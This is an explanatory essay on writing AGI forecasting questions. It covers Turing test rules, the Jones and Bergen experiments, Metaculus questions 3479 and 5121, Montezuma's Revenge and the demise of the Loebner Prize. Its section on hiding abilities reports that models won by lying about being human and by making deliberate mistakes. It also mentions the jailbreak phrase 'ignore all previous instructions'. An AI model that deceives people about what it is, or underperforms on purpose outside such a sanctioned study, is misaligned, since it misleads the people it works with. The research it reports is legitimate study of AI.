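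Suppose that each judge in the Long Bet ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. If ties were impossible, the computer would need to finish in the top two, which has a probability of one half. Ties count in its favour, which raises the probability to 9/16, or about 56%. The requirement that two judges call it human doesn't change this probability, because a computer that fails it has been ranked last by two judges, and its median rank is then too low to match those of two humans.

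The Long Bet's rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, and this omission matters more than most of the details Kurzweil and Kapor wrote down. In three trials, a perfect imitator would have an 18% chance of passing the test if it had to pass all three, 59% if it had to pass at least two, and 92% if one were enough.

Barnett's question has the most demanding format and the easiest pass mark. With five confederates, 20% of them is one person, so the machine only has to avoid coming last out of six. A perfect imitator does this with probability 5/6 for each judge. More generally, with $k$ confederates, its chance with each judge is

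$$1 - \frac{\lceil k/5 \rceil}{k+1}$$

where $\lceil k/5 \rceil$ is one fifth of $k$, rounded up. The formula gives 1/2 for a single confederate and 5/6 for five. Since only half the judges have to be satisfied, a panel of four would pass the perfect imitator 98% of the time.

| Rules | Panel assumed | Chance that a perfect imitator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 70% | 10 interrogators, each with one human and the machine | 95% |
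| Loebner silver medal | 4 judges, each with one human and the machine | 69% |
| Long Bet, single trial | 3 judges, 3 humans and the machine | 56% |
| Barnett's question | 4 judges, 5 humans and the machine | 98% |

Machines that are far from perfect can also pass at the same mark. A judge who guesses among six candidates will find the machine one time in six. If each of four experts instead finds it half the time, the machine still passes with probability 11/16, the same chance a perfect imitator has of winning the Loebner silver medal. Two hours of expert questioning may well be a harder test than 25 minutes with a journalist, but someone who reads only the format will overestimate what a pass means.

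Luck matters more when a question resolves on the first success. A weak program that each Loebner judge identifies 70% of the time would still fool at least two of four judges in 35% of contests. Over five independent contests, it would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once. A question writer can deal with this by requiring two passes in a row, using more judges, or counting failed attempts.

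### Eugene Goostman

In 2014, the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). That is enough to pass if the threshold is Turing's 30%, but too low for the Loebner silver medal, and the conversations were much too short for the Long Bet.

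The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, describes how the program did it. Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which helped to excuse strange answers. It was out of its depth most of the time, and then it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. When Marcus asked whether it read *The New Yorker*, it replied that it read so many books it couldn't remember which ones.

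Goostman had done poorly under different rules in the 2011 Loebner contest. The University of Exeter, which hosted the contest, published the full results in *Loebner Prize*. An audience of 12 staff and students chose the most human-like answers to 20 fixed questions, and Goostman came eighth out of nine with 7% of the votes. Only the top four reached the final, and none of them fooled a judge. Goostman's developers may have improved it by 2014, but the change of test probably helped too.

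The announcement did not settle the Long Bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. His rejection of the claim is more persuasive because he stood to win the bet if it had been valid.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

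The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a much stronger result in March 2025 in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

An earlier study explains the choice of three parties. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and said whether it was human. Judges said "human" for GPT-4 in 54% of cases and for actual humans in 67%, so a score above half is not necessarily a pass. In a two-party test, a judge who always says "human" will pass any machine. Turing's three-party version prevents this by making the judge choose between a human and a machine.

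For the new experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was with the human. The final data covered 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

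The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. All three language models received background such as recent news and a basic prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

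| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A perfect imitator would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher in both groups, so it seemed more human to interrogators than the real person did. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does.

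Against the four sets of rules, the result looks like this:

| Rules | Did the experiment follow the format? | Did GPT-4.5 with the persona reach the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | Yes | Yes: interrogators were right 27% of the time, and the limit is 70% |
| Loebner silver medal | No: the conversations were too short | Its rate was above one half, but no panel of four judges voted on it |
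| Long Bet | No: no two-hour interviews and only one human per game | Unknown: nobody ranked it against three humans |
| Barnett's question | No: neither the length nor the expert participants | Yes, on the rate alone: most interrogators preferred it to the only human |

Turing's prediction has therefore come true, about 25 years late, but it set a very low threshold. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also meet it without the persona, since interrogators correctly identified them 64% and 62% of the time. With the Prolific participants, even ELIZA came within three percentage points of it.

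Jones and Bergen use a stricter criterion than Turing's, under which a machine passes if interrogators do not identify it significantly more often than chance. A small sample makes this criterion easier to meet. GPT-4.5 without the persona lost 44 of its 76 games against humans on Prolific, but 76 games were too few to show that it did worse than chance. To guard against a careless pass, they included ELIZA, which interrogators did identify significantly more often than chance. The experiment could therefore detect a bad imitator, though perhaps not a mediocre one. A forecasting question should set a minimum number of games as well as a rate.

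### Objections, and longer tests

Marcus thinks the bar was "artificially low". He credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the paper's fine print makes it less convincing, and adds that fooling many people for a while is different from fooling a trained judge for hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) calls recent experiments a very simple version of the test, in which the humans do not perform well. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the conversations were text-only and lasted minutes, and that the judges were strangers who were not recruited for their skill at exposing machines.

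Jones and Bergen have partly answered the point about time with a later experiment, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65% in the five-minute experiment to 56% with the extra time. Its overall score in the five-minute experiment was also 56%, but that figure includes the undergraduates, who were better interrogators. The nine-point drop is small enough to be chance, given about 150 games in each experiment, but it is in the direction that Marcus would expect. GPT-5's lower score can't be compared with GPT-4.5's in this way because the model changed along with the time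 limit.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish. They expected the machine to do worse because less Finnish text is available for training, and they registered that prediction in advance. Thirty-six participants judged ChatGPT 5.2 against another participant, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

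In this apparent pass, the judges asked an average of only five questions each, even though the test was several times as long as Jones and Bergen's. They were also answering another judge's questions at the same time, which may explain why they asked so few. Barnett's question and the Long Bet both measure length in hours, and neither sets a minimum number of questions. A question writer who wants thorough interrogation should specify a minimum.

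The sample was also small, with 36 judges. Segersven and Henttonen subtract wrong verdicts from right ones and divide by the total, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The score was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, more than twice as many judges would be right as wrong. The result is good evidence that the machine could handle a conversation in Finnish, but only weak evidence that judges could not tell it from a human.

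Nobody in these experiments met Barnett's standard of expertise. Jones and Bergen list expert judges and tests of an hour or more as future work. It is unclear whether expertise would help. *Identity from the Outside* cites earlier results in which people familiar with language models detected them more often, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge about language models or frequent chatbot use. They relied on participants' self-reports, and their sample probably included few people who had practised exposing machines.

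One way to choose judges is by their skill at telling humans from machines. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal for a two-phase test in which organisers first find the people who are best at this and then use only them to judge the machines. For a forecasting question, this skill would be easier to verify than "expert-level understanding", which a resolver would have to judge from people's careers.

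The interrogators' questions also affect the result. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, 61% of games included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the machine's prompt. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators. But organisers could prevent such methods without changing the test's length or pass mark. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, a referee's account of an early Loebner contest, describes how the prize committee restricted the topic and tone of the conversations to give computers "a fighting chance".

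Marcus also objects to the persona. He writes that ChatGPT loses to ELIZA without it, so the result is still largely about tricks. The results only partly support this. ELIZA scored 23%. Without the persona, GPT-4o scored 21%, which is not a meaningful difference with samples of this size, and GPT-4.5 scored 36%. Still, it is striking that neither GPT model did significantly better than a program from the 1960s without the persona.

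Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This seems right for a question about what AI can do, and none of the four sets of rules forbids prompting. Segersven and Henttonen's test also weakens the complaint. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only a limit on the length of its answers.

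Jones and Bergen's reply to the charge of trickery is less convincing. They argue that tricks alone can't produce a win, since the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But if the interrogator is looking for typos, a machine can win by making more of them. Their interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other type of reason, and Segersven and Henttonen found that judges who relied on it were wrong more often than right. One Finnish judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial word as signs of a human. Questions that drew on what the judges knew about AI's technical limits worked better, though the sample was too small to be sure.

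### Why a machine has to hide what it can do

A machine can fail a Turing test by answering too well. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. Giving the exact figure would sound like a machine, but the more human answer, "no idea", is neither intelligent nor useful. Jones and Bergen's interrogators used the same clue, and they were unusually likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something.

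Turing wrote that a machine built to play the imitation game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers and, after about 30 seconds, gets an answer that is wrong by 100.

The persona prompt did much the same for GPT-4.5. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* prints parts of it, which tell the model that its spelling isn't great, it rarely uses punctuation and it would never write a full sentence when a word or two will do. The model was also supposed to be bad at maths. Reply speed can also give a machine away, so Jones and Bergen delayed each machine's messages according to the length of the reply and of the message before it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game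 about lying for the models", and Bergen says that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make.

Companies have little reason to sell a model that is good at passing the Turing test. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. A prompt prevented such failures for a few minutes, but a company could train its models to resist such prompts, and a jailbreak late in a two-hour interview might still get the model to admit that it is an AI.

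Traders have noticed how this affects long-range questions. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a market on the year an AI system will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. In the comments, one trader explained that he sold his shares because someone would have to bother to run the test and someone would have to build a leading model that would deceive people so thoroughly. He expected this to delay the answer by years, regardless of AI's abilities. Another argued that nobody would train a model to lie that well, so Kurzweil should lose the Long Bet under a literal reading of its rules. The second trader thought the bias against machines was intentional, since a machine that passed despite it would leave no room for doubt.

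Turing made a similar argument. He took seriously the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly for that reason, but replied that the objection would not matter if a machine played the game well. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure. But a forecasting question has to resolve either way. If nobody has passed Barnett's test by 2035, the reason could be that machines are still poor imitators, that they are too honest, or that nobody has paid for the judges.

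A question writer can rule out some of these explanations. The criteria can allow any prompt and any extra training, require a delay on the machine's messages, and tell judges that the confederates may look up facts, so that judges don't treat a correct figure for Norway's population as evidence of a machine. The writer can also ask whether a machine will pass if a named organisation runs the test by a certain date, and annul the question if the test isn't run. Forecasters would then not have to guess whether the test will take place, but they would still have to guess whether anyone will enter a machine that will claim to be human for two hours.

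## Combining several conditions into one question

No single test can show that an AI system is general. A chess program can beat every human player without understanding a sentence, and a chatbot that passes a Turing test may be very bad at algebra. People who write questions about AGI therefore often combine several tests and require one system to pass them all, in the hope that a system built for any one of the tests will fail the others.

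Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance of passing each test, perhaps because its developers trained it on similar problems, and a truly general system has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, requiring a system to pass four tests cuts the narrow system's chance from 30% to less than 1%, and the general system's from 90% to 66%. The question is then much less likely to resolve too early, but more likely to resolve late.

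### The last condition sets the date

If AI meets four conditions on the dates $T_1$ to $T_4$, the question resolves on the latest of them:

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

The condition that AI meets last is the binding condition. The other three have no effect on the date, however early AI meets them.

Suppose Ruth gives each of four conditions an 80% chance of being met by 2030. Her forecast for the combined question depends on how she thinks the conditions are related.

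| Relation between the four conditions | Chance that AI meets all four |
|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 80% |
| They are partly linked | 58% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| At most one of them can fail | 20% |

If the four conditions are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If a single breakthrough would deliver all four and nothing else would deliver any, the chance is 80%. For the partly linked case, suppose Ruth sees a 70% chance of fast progress, which would give each condition a 95% chance, and a 30% chance of slow progress, which would give each a 45% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, and the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.95⁴ + 0.3 × 0.45⁴, or 58%. The lowest mathematically possible figure is 20%, which would apply if no two conditions could fail together, so that the separate 20% chances of failure added up to 80%.

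Forecasters can allow for these links by taking the conditions one at a time:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)\,P(D \mid A, B, C)$$

The last term is easy to get wrong. If $D$ is playing a video game, Ruth should ask how likely AI is to manage it in a world where AI already holds convincing conversations and does school mathematics, rather than how hard the game looks today.

Combining conditions also makes the median forecast date later. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is only about 6%. That combined chance reaches 50% when each condition's chance has reached about 84%, which may be years later. Someone who sees only the combined date can't tell which condition is causing the delay.

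### Question 3479

One of Metaculus's two long-running questions on general AI, number 3479, is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and publicly announced? (Anthony, 2020). Its author, who goes by Anthony on the site, opened it on January 18, 2020 and allowed it to run until 2200. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, acknowledged that AGI is difficult to define. Anthony wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and chose four conditions:

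- The system can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande. These are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by understanding the situation. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase.
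- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600 out of 800. The training data had to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems were allowed.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

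Anthony wrote that a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. That is doubtful for the SAT condition, since about three in four test takers score below the 75th percentile.

A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions. Anthony explained that it should be integrated enough to talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while playing the game. He wanted to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task, not to test introspection.

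The requirement that a single system meet all four conditions is much of what makes this a question about generality. Without it, a company could put four specialist programs behind one chat window and claim to have met the conditions. The requirement also means that the question can resolve later than the date when the last condition is first met, because four different systems might each meet one condition years before any one system meets them all.

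The clause also leaves some cases open. A chatbot that hands the controls to a separate game-playing program would presumably fail, and a single model that does everything with different prompts would presumably pass. But a developer might train one copy of a model to play the game and another to hold conversations. The two copies would share most of their training, and a resolver would have to decide whether they were one system.

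The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later, so a vote in 2027 could establish that weakly general AI arrived in 2026.

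### How the text of 3479 changed

The question's title originally referred to "Artificial General Intelligence". By January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023) reposted the question, the title referred to a "weakly general AI system" instead. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which is dated 2020, when the question opened, but reproduces its text as of March 2023, has the new title and a limit on SAT exams in the training data. By 2026 the limit was gone, so Metaculus must have made at least two edits, one before January 2023 and one after March 2023.

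The four conditions stayed the same when the title changed. The first system to meet them would have counted as the first AGI in 2020, but only as "weakly general" in 2023. The title probably changed because, as Anthony said in the original text, his definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on human-machine parity. The 2023 text lacks that remark, but the new title makes the same point more prominently.

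The title change is an improvement for people who read only headlines. It doesn't affect how the question resolves, but it could have affected the forecasts, because some forecasters may have been predicting "AGI" in their own sense until the title changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants seem to have responded to the phrase "transformative AI" in much the same way.

Dropping the SAT limit, by contrast, made the question easier to satisfy. The limit had the sensible purpose of stopping a system from memorising exams. But developers of large language models train them on vast amounts of text from the internet and seldom publish a full list of what it contains. Even a developer who wanted to comply would have to find every SAT exam in the data, including copies on tutoring sites and in forums.

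Traders had noticed the problem. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one assumed that every current language model had seen SAT questions, and wrote that nobody would bother to exclude them from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". If so, the limit could have kept the question open indefinitely, even after AI became excellent at mathematics. Metaculus probably removed the limit for this reason. Without it, a high SAT score is weaker evidence that a system can solve problems it hasn't seen.

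An edit like this also makes it harder to compare forecasts from before and after it, because they may differ due to the edit as well as news about AI. A forecaster who expected the limit to block resolution for years would have given a late date, and the edit would have made her forecast wrong without any change in AI.

### Question 5121

Metaculus's other long-running question, number 5121, is about the first "general AI system" rather than the first "weakly general" one. Like 3479, it has four conditions and a clause requiring the system to be unified, but each condition is harder.

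| | Question 3479 | Question 5121 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Understanding and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% average on MMLU |
| Technical problems | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level programming problems from APPS, with one attempt at each |
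| Acting in an environment | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

Metaculus has also edited this question. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copied an earlier version of the criteria, which required a system to score at least 75% on every MMLU task and average 90% overall. Copies from February 2026 (Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*) and March 2026 (Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*) require only the 90% average.

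The old wording contained many more conditions than it seemed to, because MMLU has 57 subjects and "every task" meant a threshold for each. If a system had a 99% chance of reaching each threshold, and the results were independent, it would have only a 56% chance of reaching them all. Enough mistakes in one subject's official answers could have made any system fail, however capable it was. The new wording removes that risk, but it also lets a system pass with a serious weakness in one subject if it does well enough in the others, so passing is weaker evidence of competence in diverse fields.

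The system must "reliably" pass the Turing test, but a single demonstration meets that condition if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. A single demonstration is also enough for the model car. As with the Long Bet, one success in many attempts would be a much weaker result than "reliably" suggests.

The model car is the only condition that needs a robot. Alvin Ånestrand compared the question's conditions with what AI could do and found that systems were closest to meeting those on language and reasoning. Success on those conditions is likely to be closely linked, because the same models write code and answer exam questions. Progress in robotics also depends on motors, sensors and training data about movement. The combined forecast may therefore be close to a forecast for the model car alone.

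As with 3479, a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question, but a vote by the author and two experts can now settle it too, without a dispute first. The three could decide that a system meets the criteria even if nobody has shown it assembling a car. This may prevent a deadlock, but it also makes the outcome depend more on their judgment.

### Which conditions of 3479 has AI met?

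In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, claimed on X that AI had met three of the four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only "a classic Atari game". He repeated the list in March.

Mollick's summary is a reasonable guide to how far AI has come, but it doesn't follow the text of the question closely. The table compares the best-known result for each condition with what the text requires.

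| Condition | Result | Gap between the result and the text |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, with a persona, as the human in 73% of Jones and Bergen's games | The games lasted up to five minutes, and the Loebner rounds of 2018 lasted 25 |
| Winograd schemas | OpenAI reported about 78% on WinoGrande for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 | Both scores are below 90% |
| SAT mathematics | OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 | OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them |
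| Montezuma's Revenge | An OpenAI program found 22 of the 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them | The program was a specialist at the game |

The Turing test result is the strongest of the first three, because independent researchers ran and published the experiment. GPT-5 also did well in their 15-minute games. The resolver still has to decide whether this is a test "of the type that would win" a prize that no longer exists.

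GPT-3's result is the weakest. It scored close to 90% on an older set of Winograd schemas, which may be what Mollick had in mind, but the question names WinoGrande, a harder set. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-3 and would very probably pass. But a resolver would need a score from the particular system that someone put forward, and developers have little reason to report results on such an old benchmark.

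The SAT condition has also changed as people repeated it. Blockchain.News described it as "75% SAT performance", and *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated article, stated that GPT-4 had scored 75% and that this put it in the 75th percentile. A percentile is a rank among students, not a percentage of correct answers. GPT-4 did better than either phrase suggests, so the mistake doesn't change the verdict here, but it shows how quickly a condition loses its details when people summarise it in a few words.

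A bigger problem is that Mollick's list names three different systems, but the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions. GPT-4.5 could presumably have matched GPT-4 on the SAT, but OpenAI has withdrawn it, so nobody outside the company can now run the missing tests. A newer model would have to start again with all four conditions. So even an undisputed success at the Atari game wouldn't make Mollick's list satisfy the question.

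People have sometimes disagreed about which condition was keeping the question from resolving. In the comments on Manifold's "weak AGI" market, one trader thought only the Turing test and the "unified" clause remained, and called the Turing test "beyond trivial". Another replied that AI had not solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. A third bet against resolution because of both the game and the "unified" clause. These traders could have agreed about AI's general abilities and still given very different dates.

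### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It was a famous problem for AI long before Anthony wrote his question. Game-playing programs of the 2010s learned mostly by trying moves and repeating whatever raised their score. In this game, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so a program that starts by moving at random has almost nothing to learn from.

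GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reported a result of 22 rooms. Question 3479 also limits practice to 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. A program that needed the equivalent of a year of continuous play would fail, however well it played in the end. A program that could only play the game would also fail the "unified" clause, since it couldn't do the SAT or explain its moves.

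For a language model, the obstacles were different. After GPT-4's release, the software designer Andy Matuschak wrote that he was fairly confident a specially trained version of it could already meet the first three conditions. He was less sure about the game, because GPT-4 answered too slowly to play in real time. He thought running it on a dedicated machine, with a very short output for each move, would probably solve this.

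A small experiment in January 2025 suggested that seeing the game was a problem too. In an essay later published as *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar (2025) tested Operator, an OpenAI system that controls a web browser, on a simple homemade game with platforms and a ladder. The game was designed so that Operator could recognise the objects. Operator tried for seven minutes and gave up. It then fell off the ladder, and later failed to notice that it was climbing. It won after about ten minutes in total, once koratkar told it to keep pressing "up".

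The essay concluded that AI now satisfied the Montezuma condition "per its original intention", and that the whole question had seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020. This is hard to accept, because the condition is about learning the game from its visuals with the standard controls, and the essay itself says that the real game's visuals and controls seemed far beyond Operator's abilities. The experiment does show that Operator could correct its mistakes and use advice, but also that a general system in early 2025 struggled with a much easier game.

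By September 2026 this had changed enough for people to try the actual task. Joey Krug, a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, posted a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, playing Montezuma's Revenge. Krug doubted whether it met the detailed conditions of the Metaculus question.

A similar experiment shows why the exact conditions matter. In the same month, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game from 2007. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, software kept the game paused while the model thought, then carried out its chosen moves. Between moves, the model received screenshots and the position of the player's character. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses removed.

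If someone used the same setup for Montezuma's Revenge, a resolver would have to settle at least three points:

- Metaculus requires "just visual inputs". Information about the character's position is something more, so this part of the setup would probably disqualify the attempt.
- The phrase "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play" could refer to the amount of play or to its speed. If it limits only the amount, pausing is harmless. If the system has to keep up with the game, as Matuschak assumed, pausing isn't allowed.
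- The system must "learn" the game. In 2020 this suggested a program that began with no knowledge of it. A language model may have read guides that describe every room, and the text limits only how much the system plays.

These points would not have seemed urgent in 2020, when the natural candidate was a program that learned from the screen at high speed. The wording fits such a program well, but the systems that came closest to meeting all four conditions worked differently.

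Question 3479 was still open on July 26, 2026, when Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a forecast for it. A video alone wouldn't close it, because someone would also have to show that Astra, or another system, meets the other three conditions, or its developers would have to state credibly that it does.

### When nobody runs the test

The Atari game may have become the binding condition partly because nobody with a suitable system tried it. Developers run benchmarks that impress customers or help improve their models, but a game from 1984 does neither. According to Smith, Mollick joked that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", meaning that they could choose to settle the matter.

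Neglect can't explain the whole delay. Operator's trouble with a ladder in January 2025 suggests that general systems lacked the ability at that point, and Matuschak's worry about speed was technical. Neglect better explains the period since then, though nobody can say exactly when systems gained the ability, because so few people were checking. Some forecasters considered the game the most important of the four conditions, since the others consist of conversation and short written problems. On that view, it was right to keep the question open until a system met the game condition.

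A forecaster has to allow for both causes, just as Ruth had to allow for Bostrom's silence. Suppose Omar is 95% sure that AI will be able to explore all 24 rooms by a certain date, but thinks that, if it can, there is only a 50% chance that anyone will demonstrate or claim it by then. He should answer 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Nearly all of his doubt is about whether anyone will make the effort, but a reader would probably take it as doubt about what AI can do.

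Neglect also helps to explain a puzzle that Mollick raised in March. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he cited a post by Stefan Schubert and pointed out that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. Several years of rapid progress on conversation and mathematics wouldn't bring the date forward if forecasters already expected AI to meet those conditions before the Atari one. If they also came to think that nobody would run the Atari test, a later date was reasonable.

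Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), gives a rough check on how much of the delay came from the game. It allows less than 30 minutes of learning, compared with 100 hours in question 3479. In August 2025, its community median was February 2026. In October 2025, the median for question 3479 was October 2027. The medians suggest that forecasters expected some AI to master the game well before a single system met all the conditions of 3479. But the evidence is thin, because only 61 people had answered the narrower question, against about 1,700 for the combined one, and "learning to play" may be an easier standard than finding every room.

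Question writers can limit the effect of any single condition by requiring only three out of four. With four independent conditions at 80% each, this raises the chance that the question resolves yes from 41% to 82%. But a system could then qualify without meeting the condition that matters most. For question 3479, it could qualify without playing the game, and a good chatbot might pass the other three tests.

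Asking a separate question about each condition keeps the demanding standard. Forecasters can then disagree openly about the robot or the game, and readers can see which condition is causing the delay when AI has met the other three. But each question may get less attention, as Gil warned about clusters of questions.

A more direct remedy is to arrange for an organisation, named in the question, to run all four tests on the leading systems once a year, with the pauses, inputs and prompts fixed in advance. Testing software needn't cost much. CozyBlaze's run through Portal would have cost $571 at the normal price for developers. The robot in question 5121 and a panel of judges for a two-hour Turing test would cost more, but a forecasting platform could pay for both.

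## Providing for a benchmark that disappears or changes

An organisation named in a question can run out of money, change its test or close before the question resolves. A fallback clause in the criteria sets out what happens then. Without one, the resolver has to find a remedy after people have made their forecasts. This happened with the Loebner Prize, which at least three Metaculus questions relied on in different ways.

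### The end of the Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who founded and paid for the contest, died in 2016. In *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), an organiser called the traditional contest "unsustainable". So few members of the public saw it at its venue, Bletchley Park, that the organisers couldn't find a sponsor. They would help anyone who still wanted a classic Turing test at the 2019 event, but would give no medals or prize money for it.

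The 2019 contest was part of a public exhibition in Swansea. BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported that the public would judge the chatbots, with no judging panel or human competitors. According to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019), the exhibition had 17 chatbots and the event drew over 300 visitors. Mitsuku won for the fifth time, but without human competitors, no chatbot could meet the silver medal's requirement that judges mistake it for the human. In November 2020, BBC News' *Robot Bores* described the competition as "now defunct".

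Nearly eleven months later, Metaculus opened question 8025, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). The median answer from five forecasters was July 2031. They gave a 0.5% chance to dates after 2100, the only place on the scale for "never", and a 10.4% chance to a silver medal before October 20, 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. These answers would be strange from anyone who knew that the contest had stopped, though with five forecasters a single careless entry can make a large difference. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on October 27, after 33 days.

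The likely reason is that the contest no longer existed. An "annulled" outcome would probably suit this case better, since the facts were clear and the question's main assumption had failed, but Metaculus did not yet have that as a separate option. Choosing "after 2100" would have been risky because a new sponsor might have revived the prize.

The other two questions depended less directly on the contest.

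| Question | What it asks | What it needs from the contest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8025 | When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal? | The medal itself | Resolved ambiguous in October 2021 |
| 73 | Will the "silver" Turing test be passed by 2026? | Either a medal or just the standard for one | Closed at 60%, and still waiting for a ruling in December 2024 |
| 3479 | When will one system pass a test "of the type" that would win silver, and meet three other conditions? | A description of the test | Still open in July 2026 |

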